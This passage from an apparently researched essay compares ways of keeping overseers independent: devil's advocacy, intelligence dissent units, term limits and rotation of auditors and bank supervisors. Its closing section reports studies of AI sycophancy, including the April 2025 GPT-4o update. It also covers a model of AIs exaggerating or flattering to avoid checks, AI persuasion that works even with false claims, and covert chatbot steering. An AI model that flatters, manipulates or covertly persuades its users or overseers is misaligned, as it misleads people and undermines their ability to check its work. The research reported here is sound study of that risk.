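George wanted presidents to get the benefits of disagreement without first suffering a disaster. Under his scheme, multiple advocacy, an executive hears a structured debate between real advocates of competing options. George sets three requirements. The executive must make sure that someone argues for each interesting option. The executive must also even out or compensate for differences in advocates' resources, such as staff, information, bargaining skill and access to the president. Finally, someone must watch for malfunctions in the process and correct them before they affect the decision. The second requirement has a parallel in the theory of competing senders, where competition reliably reveals more information only if each side can add to what the others disclose.

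George identified nine malfunctions by studying American decisions about whether to intervene abroad or escalate. A president and his advisers may agree too quickly on what the problem is and how to respond. They may debate too narrow a range of options, or nobody may speak for an unpopular one. Advisers may settle their differences in private and present a unanimous recommendation, or agree among themselves that the president faces a hard decision and then fail to tell him. The president may depend on one channel of information, or on a plan whose assumptions only its supporters have examined. He may hear an objection and not ask anyone qualified to look into it. Or he may be impressed by a consensus without knowing how firm it is or how his advisers reached it.

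The last four fit the Bay of Pigs well. The usual example of advisers who fail to raise a hard decision comes from the Korean War. In November 1950, officials feared that General Douglas MacArthur's advance would bring China into the war but did not press Truman to stop him. This example is less clear than it once seemed because, as George points out, Chinese troops broke off contact after the alarm peaked on 9 November. By 21 November Acheson, then secretary of state, was fairly optimistic, so he may have stayed quiet because he had stopped worrying.

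George gave the job of running the process to the president's national security adviser, as a neutral "custodian-manager". He didn't want this official to also advise on policy, defend it in public, protect the president's personal power or carry out decisions. An official who does any of these has a stake in what the president hears. The career of McGeorge Bundy, who held the post under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, shows how hard it is to keep the jobs separate. In 1964 Bundy helped to stop a plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles. By one account he was protecting Johnson's freedom to choose, and by others he secretly opposed the fleet and had waited for a chance to stop it.

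*Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) describes a comparison of two decisions on Vietnam that favours George's approach. In 1954 Eisenhower had advisers with different views debate in front of him, and he decided not to send troops. Johnson, who wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering" according to a memo by his CIA director, escalated the war in 1965. But George admits that the 1954 debate was vigorous but badly informed. The army's detailed study of what a war would require seems to have reached Eisenhower only after he had made up his mind.

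### Cost, delay and a weak manager

I. M. Destler, then at the Brookings Institution, doubted that George's manager would have enough power to do the job. In *Comment* (1972), he complains that reformers define such roles carefully but pay little attention to where the official will get leverage over cabinet members. George modelled the role on Robert Cutler, who ran the process for Eisenhower, but Destler thought Cutler had far less influence than the scheme would need. An official in this position must get most of his authority from the president's confidence. The easiest way to win that confidence is to give useful advice, which is the first thing George wanted him to avoid.

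Open debate also makes it politically harder for a president to reject advice. Destler quotes Sorensen's remark that a president who chooses between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers. If a cabinet officer has committed his prestige to an option, the president will be slow to overrule him, because the president still needs him to be credible afterwards. A debate in front of colleagues makes the officer's defeat more visible.

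Debate also takes time. Hilsman wrote in 1959 that policy-making by open argument works when decisions are not urgent. George concedes that crises strain multiple advocacy just when a president most needs it. The ExComm could spend six days on its papers because the discovery of the missiles stayed secret and not all of them were ready to fire yet.

George's reply, *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler* (1972), cites six cases in which multiple advocacy seems to have helped restrain a questionable choice, including Vietnam in 1954, Laos in 1961 and the missile crisis. He also complains that Destler never explained what was wrong with George's criticisms of the existing system, in which Henry Kissinger's staff controlled the flow of options to President Nixon. George thought that system gave one man conflicting roles and cut the president off from argument. It is fair to press Destler on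 this, but it doesn't answer Destler's doubts about leverage. In practice, multiple advocacy depends on a president who wants to hear disagreement and will back the official who arranges it.

### How dissenters become tame

An executive who can't arrange a real debate can appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured option regardless of their own view. The psychologist Irving Janis recommended this to protect against groupthink, his term for when a close group under pressure stops questioning its assumptions. But a devil's advocate can achieve little, as happened in the Johnson administration.

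James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House until 1966 and opposed the escalation in Vietnam. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes how, when George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They invited him to speak his piece from time to time, but the escalation continued. Thomson assumes that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and the others felt that they had given the other side a full hearing. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson was his employer's "favorite dove" and admits that he enjoyed it.

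Ball meant what he said, but the label "devil's advocate" let his colleagues treat his judgement as a performance. This can deprive a president of information. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all plans are bad, and a sincere adviser objects to 80 percent of the bad ones and 20 percent of the good ones. An objection from this adviser raises the chance that the plan is bad from 50 to 80 percent, and silence lowers it to 20 percent. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the fact of the objection leaves the chance at 50 percent. The president can still learn from the flaws the devil's advocate points out, but only by examining them. If the president believes that a sincere dissenter is playing a part, the fact of the dissenter's objection will not change the president's estimate either.

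Other dissenters silenced themselves. Thomson describes an "effectiveness trap", in which officials give way on one issue, and stay in their jobs, so that colleagues will still listen to them on the next. Officials who objected did risk losing influence. According to an account that George cites, Vice President Hubert Humphrey tried to stop the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965, and the White House shut him out of its inner councils for some months until he decided to "get back on the team". The administration also used its doubters to answer critics. Thomson's senior colleague, who doubted the war and had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent about three-quarters of his time on public relations.

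As Thomson says, things might have gone wrong faster if Ball had kept silent. Thomson's essay is a participant's account, written in anger during the war. It is more convincing on how the meetings felt than on whether any arrangement of advisers would have changed Johnson's mind.

### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

Psychologists and management researchers have tested devil's advocacy on people making business decisions. In a typical experiment, reported in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants developed strategies for a company described in a written case. Some received only an expert's analysis and proposals. Others received devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, which sets the proposed plan against a rival plan built on different assumptions. A control group received none of these.

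Early experiments of this kind had conflicting results. Charles Schwenk pooled them in a 1990 meta-analysis and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice alone, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. Valacich and Schwenk's later paper, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, credits past research with showing that both techniques improve on expert advice alone. On either reading, having someone argue a contrived case seems to improve decisions.

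Groups that agree tend to ask for information that supports the option they already prefer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) examined this bias in 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Having a member who really disagreed reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

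In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a better devil's advocate could match a sincere dissenter. They tried three kinds: one whose own opinion the group didn't know, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. The sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than any of them. Even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the position, being assigned to argue it weakened the effect, much as it had for Ball.

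The volunteers in these experiments did not risk their careers or exclusion from later meetings, as government advisers might, so a government may find sincere dissenters hard to keep. The results still favour choosing advisers who already disagree, as George proposed, over assigning somebody to disagree. George and Stern (2002), in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, reviewed three decades of research and came to a similar view. They found that devil's advocacy helped somewhat against conformity, despite serious difficulties in practice. Multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors, but governments had applied it so unevenly that it was hard to evaluate.

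### A devil's advocate with an office

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, surprising both Israeli and American intelligence. Israel and the United States then considered making the devil's advocate a permanent institution.

*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how CIA director William Colby asked for an "automatic challenge" to consensus and his staff spent most of a year on a proposal. Senior officials objected that role-playing drives people to extreme positions. They also asked what policymakers should do with a contrary view that the agencies themselves did not believe. The staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect. In February 1975 Colby received a compromise that would have appointed a devil's advocate only for unusually important papers, and Marchio found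 no sign that he acted on it. The CIA finally set up a "Red Cell" for unconventional analysis two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the agencies still misjudged Iraq's weapons a year later.

Israel created a unit within military intelligence, known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". According to Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, experienced officers in the unit write papers arguing against the analytical departments' assessments, and the papers go straight to the head of military intelligence and all the main decision-makers. They also write about dangerous developments that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Separately, any analyst may send a "different opinion" memo criticising his or her own department. Kuperwasser says that senior officers don't hold these memos against the analysts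 who write them, but that analysts seldom write them. He suggests this may be because the official assessments already include their views. He had run the research division himself, so analysts may not have told him about other reasons.

The commission that investigated the 1973 failure had also wanted the prime minister to have an independent intelligence adviser. The agencies resisted, and so did successive prime ministers, who did not want anyone between them and the intelligence chiefs. Military intelligence therefore kept its dominant position. The Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* reports that every public commission to consider the matter has worried that this dominance prevents competing analysis.

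*Intelligence Supervision*, a review by the Israeli think tank INSS of a 2023 book on the unit, gives a less reassuring account than Kuperwasser's. The unit's job is to unsettle people, which strains its relations with the analysts. It is tiny compared with the organisation it checks and can't read everything the analysts read. Its influence has varied with how much the head of military intelligence trusted its chief. The book proposes judging the unit by whether it stimulates competition between interpretations, rather than by whether its own assessments prove correct. This standard suits a unit that often has to argue for unlikely possibilities, but it makes the unit's record hard to assess.

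In the autumn of 2023 the unit correctly warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the unit's head challenged four times, in the weeks before the attack of 7 October, the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He did so at two intelligence meetings and in papers of 21 and 26 September, which he says went to decision-makers throughout the army and the government. He argued that Hamas would act because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The account comes from a letter he wrote that December, when he had every reason to remember his warnings as stronger than they were, though the two papers are dated before the attack.

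Unlike the doubts about the Iraqi source Curveball, these warnings apparently reached the top without anyone softening them. But their readers knew the unit existed to contradict the official view, and may have discounted them for that reason. As reported, the argument also rested on regional politics and gave no details of an attack.

Other people in military intelligence had the details. Lawfare describes a report by Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, on a Hamas exercise that rehearsed storming an army post and taking 200 to 250 hostages. Hamas took 251 on 7 October. Junior officials say that they alerted senior officers to the report and that the officers ignored it. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in the unit emailed senior officers that the plan no longer existed only on paper. IDA, an American research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to the sergeant's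 warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant sincerely disagreed and had evidence, but was no more persuasive than the official devil's advocate.

The Jerusalem Post reported that the army's own investigations examined how far its intelligence officers had tolerated dissent. Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that dozens of intelligence reservists have since complained to the state comptroller that the intelligence directorate still silences dissent. In September 2026 the army dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer. He allegedly disregarded detailed warnings, according to *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* (Swan, 2026), and has formally objected to being held personally responsible. On the third anniversary of the attack, *Will Israelis ever find out what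 failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reported that the government's critics warned that evidence was being lost and that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry. Much of the official account of how the army treated dissenters therefore still comes from the army itself.

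## Term limits and rotation: replacing the overseer before capture sets in

The Israeli army dismissed its Gaza Division intelligence officer about three years after the warnings he allegedly disregarded. Term limits and rotation replace people on a schedule instead, before anything has gone wrong. The argument for them has three premises:

1. An agent needs time to capture an overseer, because trust, friendship and shared ways of thinking build up slowly.
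2. Replacing the overseer wipes out the influence the agent has gained.
3. The newcomer can do the job roughly as well as the person who left.

Cultural capture of bank supervisors, which is thought to work through personal ties and a shared identity, would fit the first two. But some kinds of capture take no time to develop, and a newcomer's inexperience can make them worse.

### Term limits in American legislatures

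A state legislature is supposed to check the governor and the agencies that spend the state's money. Between 1990 and 1994, 21 states limited how long their legislators could serve, mostly through ballot initiatives. Supporters hoped that legislators with short careers would owe less to entrenched interest groups. Six states later dropped the limits (Niemi and Rulison, 2011, *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*). The most common limit in the other fifteen is eight years in each chamber.

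Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 for *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*. They found that term limits had almost no effect on what kind of people won office, but gave governors and agencies more influence over legislation, and majority party leaders and committee chairs less. An earlier survey by Carey, Niemi and Powell, in *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, also found that power moved towards governors, and possibly towards the legislatures' staff.

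Budgets give firmer evidence of who has power than surveys of people's opinions, because one can compare what a governor asked for with what the legislature passed. Cain and Kousser (2004), in *Adapting to Term Limits*, did this for California, where Proposition 140 of 1990 limited members to six years in the Assembly and eight in the Senate. They compared two budgets from before the limits with two from afterwards, matching them by the governor's party and the state of the economy. In health care, higher education and business services, the legislature made roughly half as many changes to the governor's proposals after the limits. It also ordered fewer audits of state agencies and asked them for less information. One Senate committee chair said that the bureaucracies "know that they can wait us out".

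Proposition 140 also cut the legislature's staff budget, and the professional, nonpartisan offices lost the most. California's legislators therefore lost experienced colleagues and independent experts at about the same time, and the budget comparison can't separate the two effects. Figures for other states, from Kousser (2025), in *Legislatures Under Stress*, help a little by showing how far each legislature changed the spending its governor had requested.

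| State | Term limits | Change to governor's request, earlier period | Change to governor's request, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | 16.2% | 6.7% |
| Colorado | Yes | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Oregon | Yes | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Maine | Yes | 26.5% | 19.2% |
| Illinois | No | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| New Mexico | No | 2.1% | 5.1% |

All four legislatures with term limits made smaller changes to the budget than before, while the two without limits made larger ones. Six states is a small sample, and the pattern is uneven within states. In California the change to health spending fell from 26.8 to 3.6 percent, but the change to higher education spending stayed just under 10 percent. Still, the budgets and the surveys both indicate that power moved towards the executive.

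The newcomers handled some parts of the job better than others. Cain and Kousser found that California's class of 1996 got about as many of its bills passed in its first year as the class of 1986 had. But committees in both chambers became much less likely to stop bills, and their chairs had less experience. The term-limited legislature did successfully investigate a scandal involving the state's insurance commissioner, but Cain and Kousser attributed this success largely to the skills of particular legislators.

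### Did lobbyists gain or lose?

The findings conflict most over lobbyists. *On the Outside Looking In* (2001), a survey of lobbyists in five states with term limits, found strong agreement that power had moved to governors, agencies and interest groups. Niemi and Rulison report that new legislators depend more on lobbyists for information but are also more suspicious of them, and that lobbyists have to keep introducing themselves to new members. Kousser's 2025 summary seems to include lobbyists' influence among the things that did not change.

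Part of the disagreement may come from treating lobbyists as a single group. *K Street on main* (Strickland and Crosson 2022) studies lobbyists who work for several clients at once. These lobbyists tend to sell their access to powerful legislators more than their knowledge of policy, so they should suffer most when those legislators leave. The paper uses registration records from 1986 to 2013 to measure the share of possible client pairs in each state that had a lobbyist in common. For example, 20 clients form 190 possible pairs, so if three pairs share a lobbyist, the state's score is 3/190, or about 1.6 percent.

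The average score rose from 1.7 percent in 1989 to 3.2 percent in 2011. States with term limits scored about half a percentage point lower than similar states without them, and scores were also lower where turnover of any kind was higher. This is evidence that replacing legislators breaks up the relationships lobbyists have built. It doesn't show that lobbyists as a whole lost influence, because the score measures contracts, not results. An interest group could gain from facing less knowledgeable legislators even as its best-connected lobbyist lost business.

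There is less evidence that legislative staff took over. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* reports the writer Greenblatt's view that there is little evidence of staff imposing their opinions on inexperienced members. In California, the cuts left staff with little ability to do so. The evidence on party leaders is also divided. Carey and his colleagues found that leaders lost influence, while Cain and Kousser found that California's leaders changed more often but remained central and kept receiving about the same share of campaign money.

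### Rotating auditors

American law requires a public company's lead audit partner to hand over to another partner after five years, though the company can keep the same audit firm. Researchers obtained confidential data on these changes from the board that oversees American auditors. CPA Practice Advisor reports that the data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014.

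*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz) found no evidence that audits got worse on average the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved them. Audit hours rose and fees fell after a change of partner, and both trends reversed as the new partner settled in. Firms prepared for the change by "shadowing", which helps a successor learn the client's business before taking charge.

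The study only weakly supports the idea that familiarity corrupts auditors, but it isn't strong evidence against it either. Few partners in the study could have stayed long past five years, so the results don't show what would happen after fifteen. Five years may be short enough to prevent the problem. Or the partner's familiarity with the client may never have been the main problem. The client still pays the firm after the partner changes, so the new partner has much the same reason to keep the client happy.

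Replacing the whole firm would break more of these ties. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), a working paper, found that changes of firm were more disruptive than scheduled changes of partner, and more likely to affect audit quality. But American law doesn't require companies to change audit firms. Companies that choose to change may have quarrelled with their auditor or already be in trouble, so these cases are a poor guide to what mandatory rotation would do.

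Rotation does little good if the agent can choose its next overseer. Gujarat required plants to change audit firms after at most three years, but the audit reports were still worthless before the reforms. The plant chose each new auditor, so an auditor could be corrupt from the first visit.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

American banks can often choose their regulator by choosing a state or national charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous regulators became more critical. Such choices make it hard to compare regulators. If a lenient agency oversees riskier banks, its leniency may have made them riskier or attracted banks that were already risky.

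*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) gets around the problem by studying a rotation already in place. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Both sides apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

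The study compares each bank with itself, so lasting differences between banks can't explain the results. Federal and state examiners take turns on a set schedule, so neither is more likely to arrive when a bank is in difficulty. Any remaining systematic difference in ratings must come from the supervisors, either because they judge the same bank differently or because the bank behaves differently for them. The study covers 1996 to 2010. The banks were mostly small and needed a rating of 1 or 2 to be in the programme.

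| Change in a bank's rating | Federal examiners' share | State examiners' share |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Most examinations did not change a bank's overall rating. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that federal examiners, at their first examination, downgraded about 7 banks in 100 after subtracting upgrades, and that state examiners then reversed much of this by upgrading about 5 in 100 at the next examination.

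Banks also adjusted to the schedule, which let them prepare for stricter federal oversight. They reported more bad loans and held more capital while a federal agency was in charge, and some of their figures began to change in the two quarters before its examiners arrived.

Leniency seems to have done harm. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, and a bank whose gap was one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to fall into serious distress later. Agarwal and his co-authors warn that this doesn't prove leniency caused the trouble. Many of these banks had faced both supervisors in every cycle before the alternation began. The study found that once the supervisors started taking turns, those banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar national banks, while their capital fell slightly. The change reduced paperwork but seems to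 have made supervision laxer.

### Why the state supervisors were softer

The state supervisors' leniency looks only partly like capture. They were more lenient when the local economy was weak. The gap between the two sets of ratings was about 50 percent wider when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher. State supervisors may have been protecting local jobs and lending, which is a different aim from protecting bankers.

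Lack of skill also seems to have mattered. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, were closer to the federal standard. So were states whose examiners more often went on to jobs in finance, which is the opposite of what we would expect if examiners had been going easy on banks in the hope of being hired. The researchers take these moves as a sign that the examiners were good at their work.

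State agencies were especially lenient towards large banks, which pay them more because fees rise with a bank's assets. This is some evidence of capture, but large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, so the finding fits the other explanations too.

The results on experience suggest that long service can make an overseer stricter. They don't refute the first premise, though, because they measure an examiner's total years in the job, which may include none with the bank being examined. The study shows what happens when two agencies with different aims take turns, but it doesn't test whether an individual examiner grows softer on a bank over time.

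### Familiarity and expertise

How long an overseer should stay depends on how fast they learn and how fast they lose their independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer recognises 40 percent of problems in the first year, then 60, 75, 85, 90 and 90 percent over the next five years. In the first year they report every problem they recognise, but growing friendship with the agent reduces the share they report by ten percentage points a year. Multiplying the two percentages for each year gives the share of all problems that the overseer reports, which rises from 40 percent in the first year to 60 percent in the third, then falls to 45 percent by the sixth.

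The table shows the average share of problems reported over a whole term. In the second row, the job is easy enough that even a newcomer recognises 90 percent of problems. In the last row, the job is hard but the overseer stays fully independent.

| Length of term in years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard job, independence fades | 40% | 47% | 51% | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Easy job, independence fades | 90% | 86% | 81% | 77% | 72% | 68% |
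| Hard job, independence lasts | 40% | 50% | 58% | 65% | 70% | 73% |

Replacing the overseer every year is best for the easy job, and measuring the smoke from a chimney in Gujarat is close to that. For the hard job, a term of about five years is best if the overseer's independence fades. If it doesn't fade, rotation only wastes experience. Auditing a large American company looks more like this last case, at least for the first five years.

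The example understates one risk of new overseers. It assumes that an overseer who doesn't recognise a problem will miss it, but the overseer may ask the agent for an explanation. A new legislator who doesn't understand an agency's budget, for instance, is likely to have the agency explain it. The free but inaccurate study in the theory of soft capture works the same way. Capture through information can therefore begin on an overseer's first day, and each replacement gives the agent another newcomer to brief.

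Familiarity between overseer and agent is a greater danger than lost expertise when the agent's influence rests on friendship or favours, the work is quick to learn, and the new overseer has independent sources of information. The reverse is true when the work takes years to learn and the agent supplies most of the information and outlasts the overseer. Term limits in state legislatures weakened lobbyists who relied on personal connections, but strengthened agencies whose staff knew the budget better than any new legislator could. Most governors have term limits too, but they start with a large staff, and the career officials beneath them stay on.

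An institution can keep some of the benefits of rotation by storing knowledge somewhere the agent doesn't control. Audit firms do this by having the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one, though the successor may also pick up the outgoing partner's blind spots. Many legislatures now train new members and hire more experienced staff. California's training programme did not noticeably help new members pass bills, but Cain and Kousser still recommended more training, particularly in how to oversee agencies. They also wanted to restore staffing at the nonpartisan office that analyses the state's budget and give it a larger role. Finally, they proposed letting members serve all of their 14 years in one chamber, so that committee chairs would have time to learn their subjects. In 2012 California's voters approved a similar change, with a limit of 12 years.

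## AI systems and those who check them: influence measured so far

People who oversee AI systems rely heavily on the systems' own reports, much as new legislators rely on an agency to explain its own budget. Researchers have started to measure how far AI systems can sway people by flattering them, arguing with them or wearing down their attention, and whether one AI system can sway another that is checking it.

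Most of these experiments studied users, who ask an AI system for help with their own decisions. An overseer has to judge the system's work, and may have more expertise or less patience than a user. The evidence on overseers is more limited. It comes from one company's review of its own product launch, some research on programmers who supervise coding agents, a small test of AI auditors, nine people who judged transcripts, and a Google training run.

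### Approval as a training signal

A model trained to earn people's approval can learn to agree with them, like Prendergast's yes-men. Such training went visibly wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and because it had made several changes at once,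 it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI was the overseer here, because it had to decide whether the new version was fit to release. Its automated tests looked good, though none tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The user trial measured whether people were pleased, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model was sycophantic. The expert testers were the closest thing OpenAI had to an independent channel, and the company later admitted that overruling them was a mistake.

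### Does sycophantic advice mislead people?

Two experiments from 2026 seem to have opposite results. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, people told a chatbot their guess at the rule and their confidence in it, and the chatbot gave them further examples. Whether people discovered the rule depended on how the chatbot chose those examples.

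| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Freely, with instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Freely, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot, in the last row, did about as badly as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount.

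Batista and Griffiths explain this without assuming that people are biased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives equal odds to "even numbers going up by two", which allows 10 sequences, and the true rule, "any even numbers", which allows 100. A random example of the true rule will contradict the narrow guess 90 percent of the time. But if the chatbot picks only examples that fit the narrow guess, each one is ten times as likely under that guess as under the true rule. The person's confidence in the wrong answer rises from 50 to 91 percent after one example and to 99 percent after two. The person reasons correctly from the examples but wrongly assumes that they don't depend on the guess. The judge who doesn't know how the prosecutor designed the investigation makes a similar mistake.

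Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more encouraging result. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to forecast the stock market. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, making 63 percent more arguments for the side a person already favoured than against it. Yet it left people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without it. It also improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

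The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared slanted advice with no advice, while Batista and Griffiths compared slanted examples with unbiased ones. Sycophantic advice can be better than no advice and still much worse than honest advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot could also offer useful facts, whereas a badly chosen example in Batista and Griffiths's number game gave people almost no information.

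Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and discount it. Those who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who didn't. In a third group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to be far more sycophantic than the models people were used to, and most of the convergence disappeared. If this explanation is right, an overseer could learn to allow for a model's usual slant but would have to learn again after an update like the one in April 2025. Both experiments studied users, so neither shows whether overseers make this adjustment.

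### Checking only the surprises

Sycophancy might also arise without any reward for agreement. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company whose AI system is very reliable in the subjects it advertises, such as mathematics, but less reliable in the subject a user cares about, such as tax. The company wants the system to look equally reliable in both.

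In this theoretical model, if the user checks every answer equally often, the company can make a weak AI system look stronger by having it exaggerate its disagreement with the user rather than agree. This works because a well-informed source has strong evidence, so its honest answers often differ greatly from what the user already thought. A poorly informed source should stay closer to the user's view.

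Suppose the true answer varies around the user's initial estimate with a variance of 1. Honest answers from a model that resolves a share β of this uncertainty will have a variance of β. If the advertised β is 0.8 but the model manages only 0.5 on tax, and nobody checks, the company does best to multiply each departure from the user's view by

√(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 1.26.

The answers then vary exactly as much as those of the advertised model. Checking discourages exaggeration because it shows how far the answers fall from the truth. But even if the user checks every answer, the company still does best by exaggerating by about 9 percent in this example.

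The result can reverse if the user mostly checks surprising answers. A check hurts a weak model on average, since even its honest answers tend to be further from the truth. The company can reduce the number of checks by moving some answers towards what the user already believes. If surprising answers attract enough extra checking, some answers become sycophantic, even though the company's only gain from agreement is less scrutiny.

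Pillar described intelligence managers who questioned unwelcome drafts more closely than welcome ones, and an AI overseer with limited time might well do the same. But Cheng and Reshidi's paper is theoretical. It assumes that the company chooses how the model reports in order to protect its reputation, and that the user's checking habits are fixed. It shows how selective checking could produce sycophancy, but does not measure how much of the sycophancy in real models selective checking causes.

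### One conversation against eight weeks

AI systems can also change people's minds by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how many more points AI moved it.

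| Persuaders | Points gained | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human reply length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

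In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers asked the policy questions again five to ten months later, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

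The participants described above had agreed to sit through an argument, which chatbot users rarely do. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

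Eight weeks of covert steering moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure of opinion showed a slight effect. Despite the researchers' efforts to create openings, 40 percent of the targeted users never saw the payment mentioned. Among those who did, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's. Passing remarks are weak arguments, but they were enough to make targeted users rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and be less willing to keep using it.

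Velez and colleagues used a deliberately cautious instruction and did not retrain the model to be persuasive, so a determined company might achieve more. But they also chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change.

Overseers are in neither situation, but in one respect they are closer to the people in the open conversation. A chatbot has few chances to mention basic income to someone planning a holiday, whereas an AI agent that asks a programmer to approve its plan has already raised the subject on which it might mislead, and the programmer is supposed to read what it says. But overseers may be harder to persuade. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller with people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Hackenburg and colleagues name the persuasion of human auditors as a danger, but their experiments measured policy opinions and donations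 to charity.

### Overseers who stop looking

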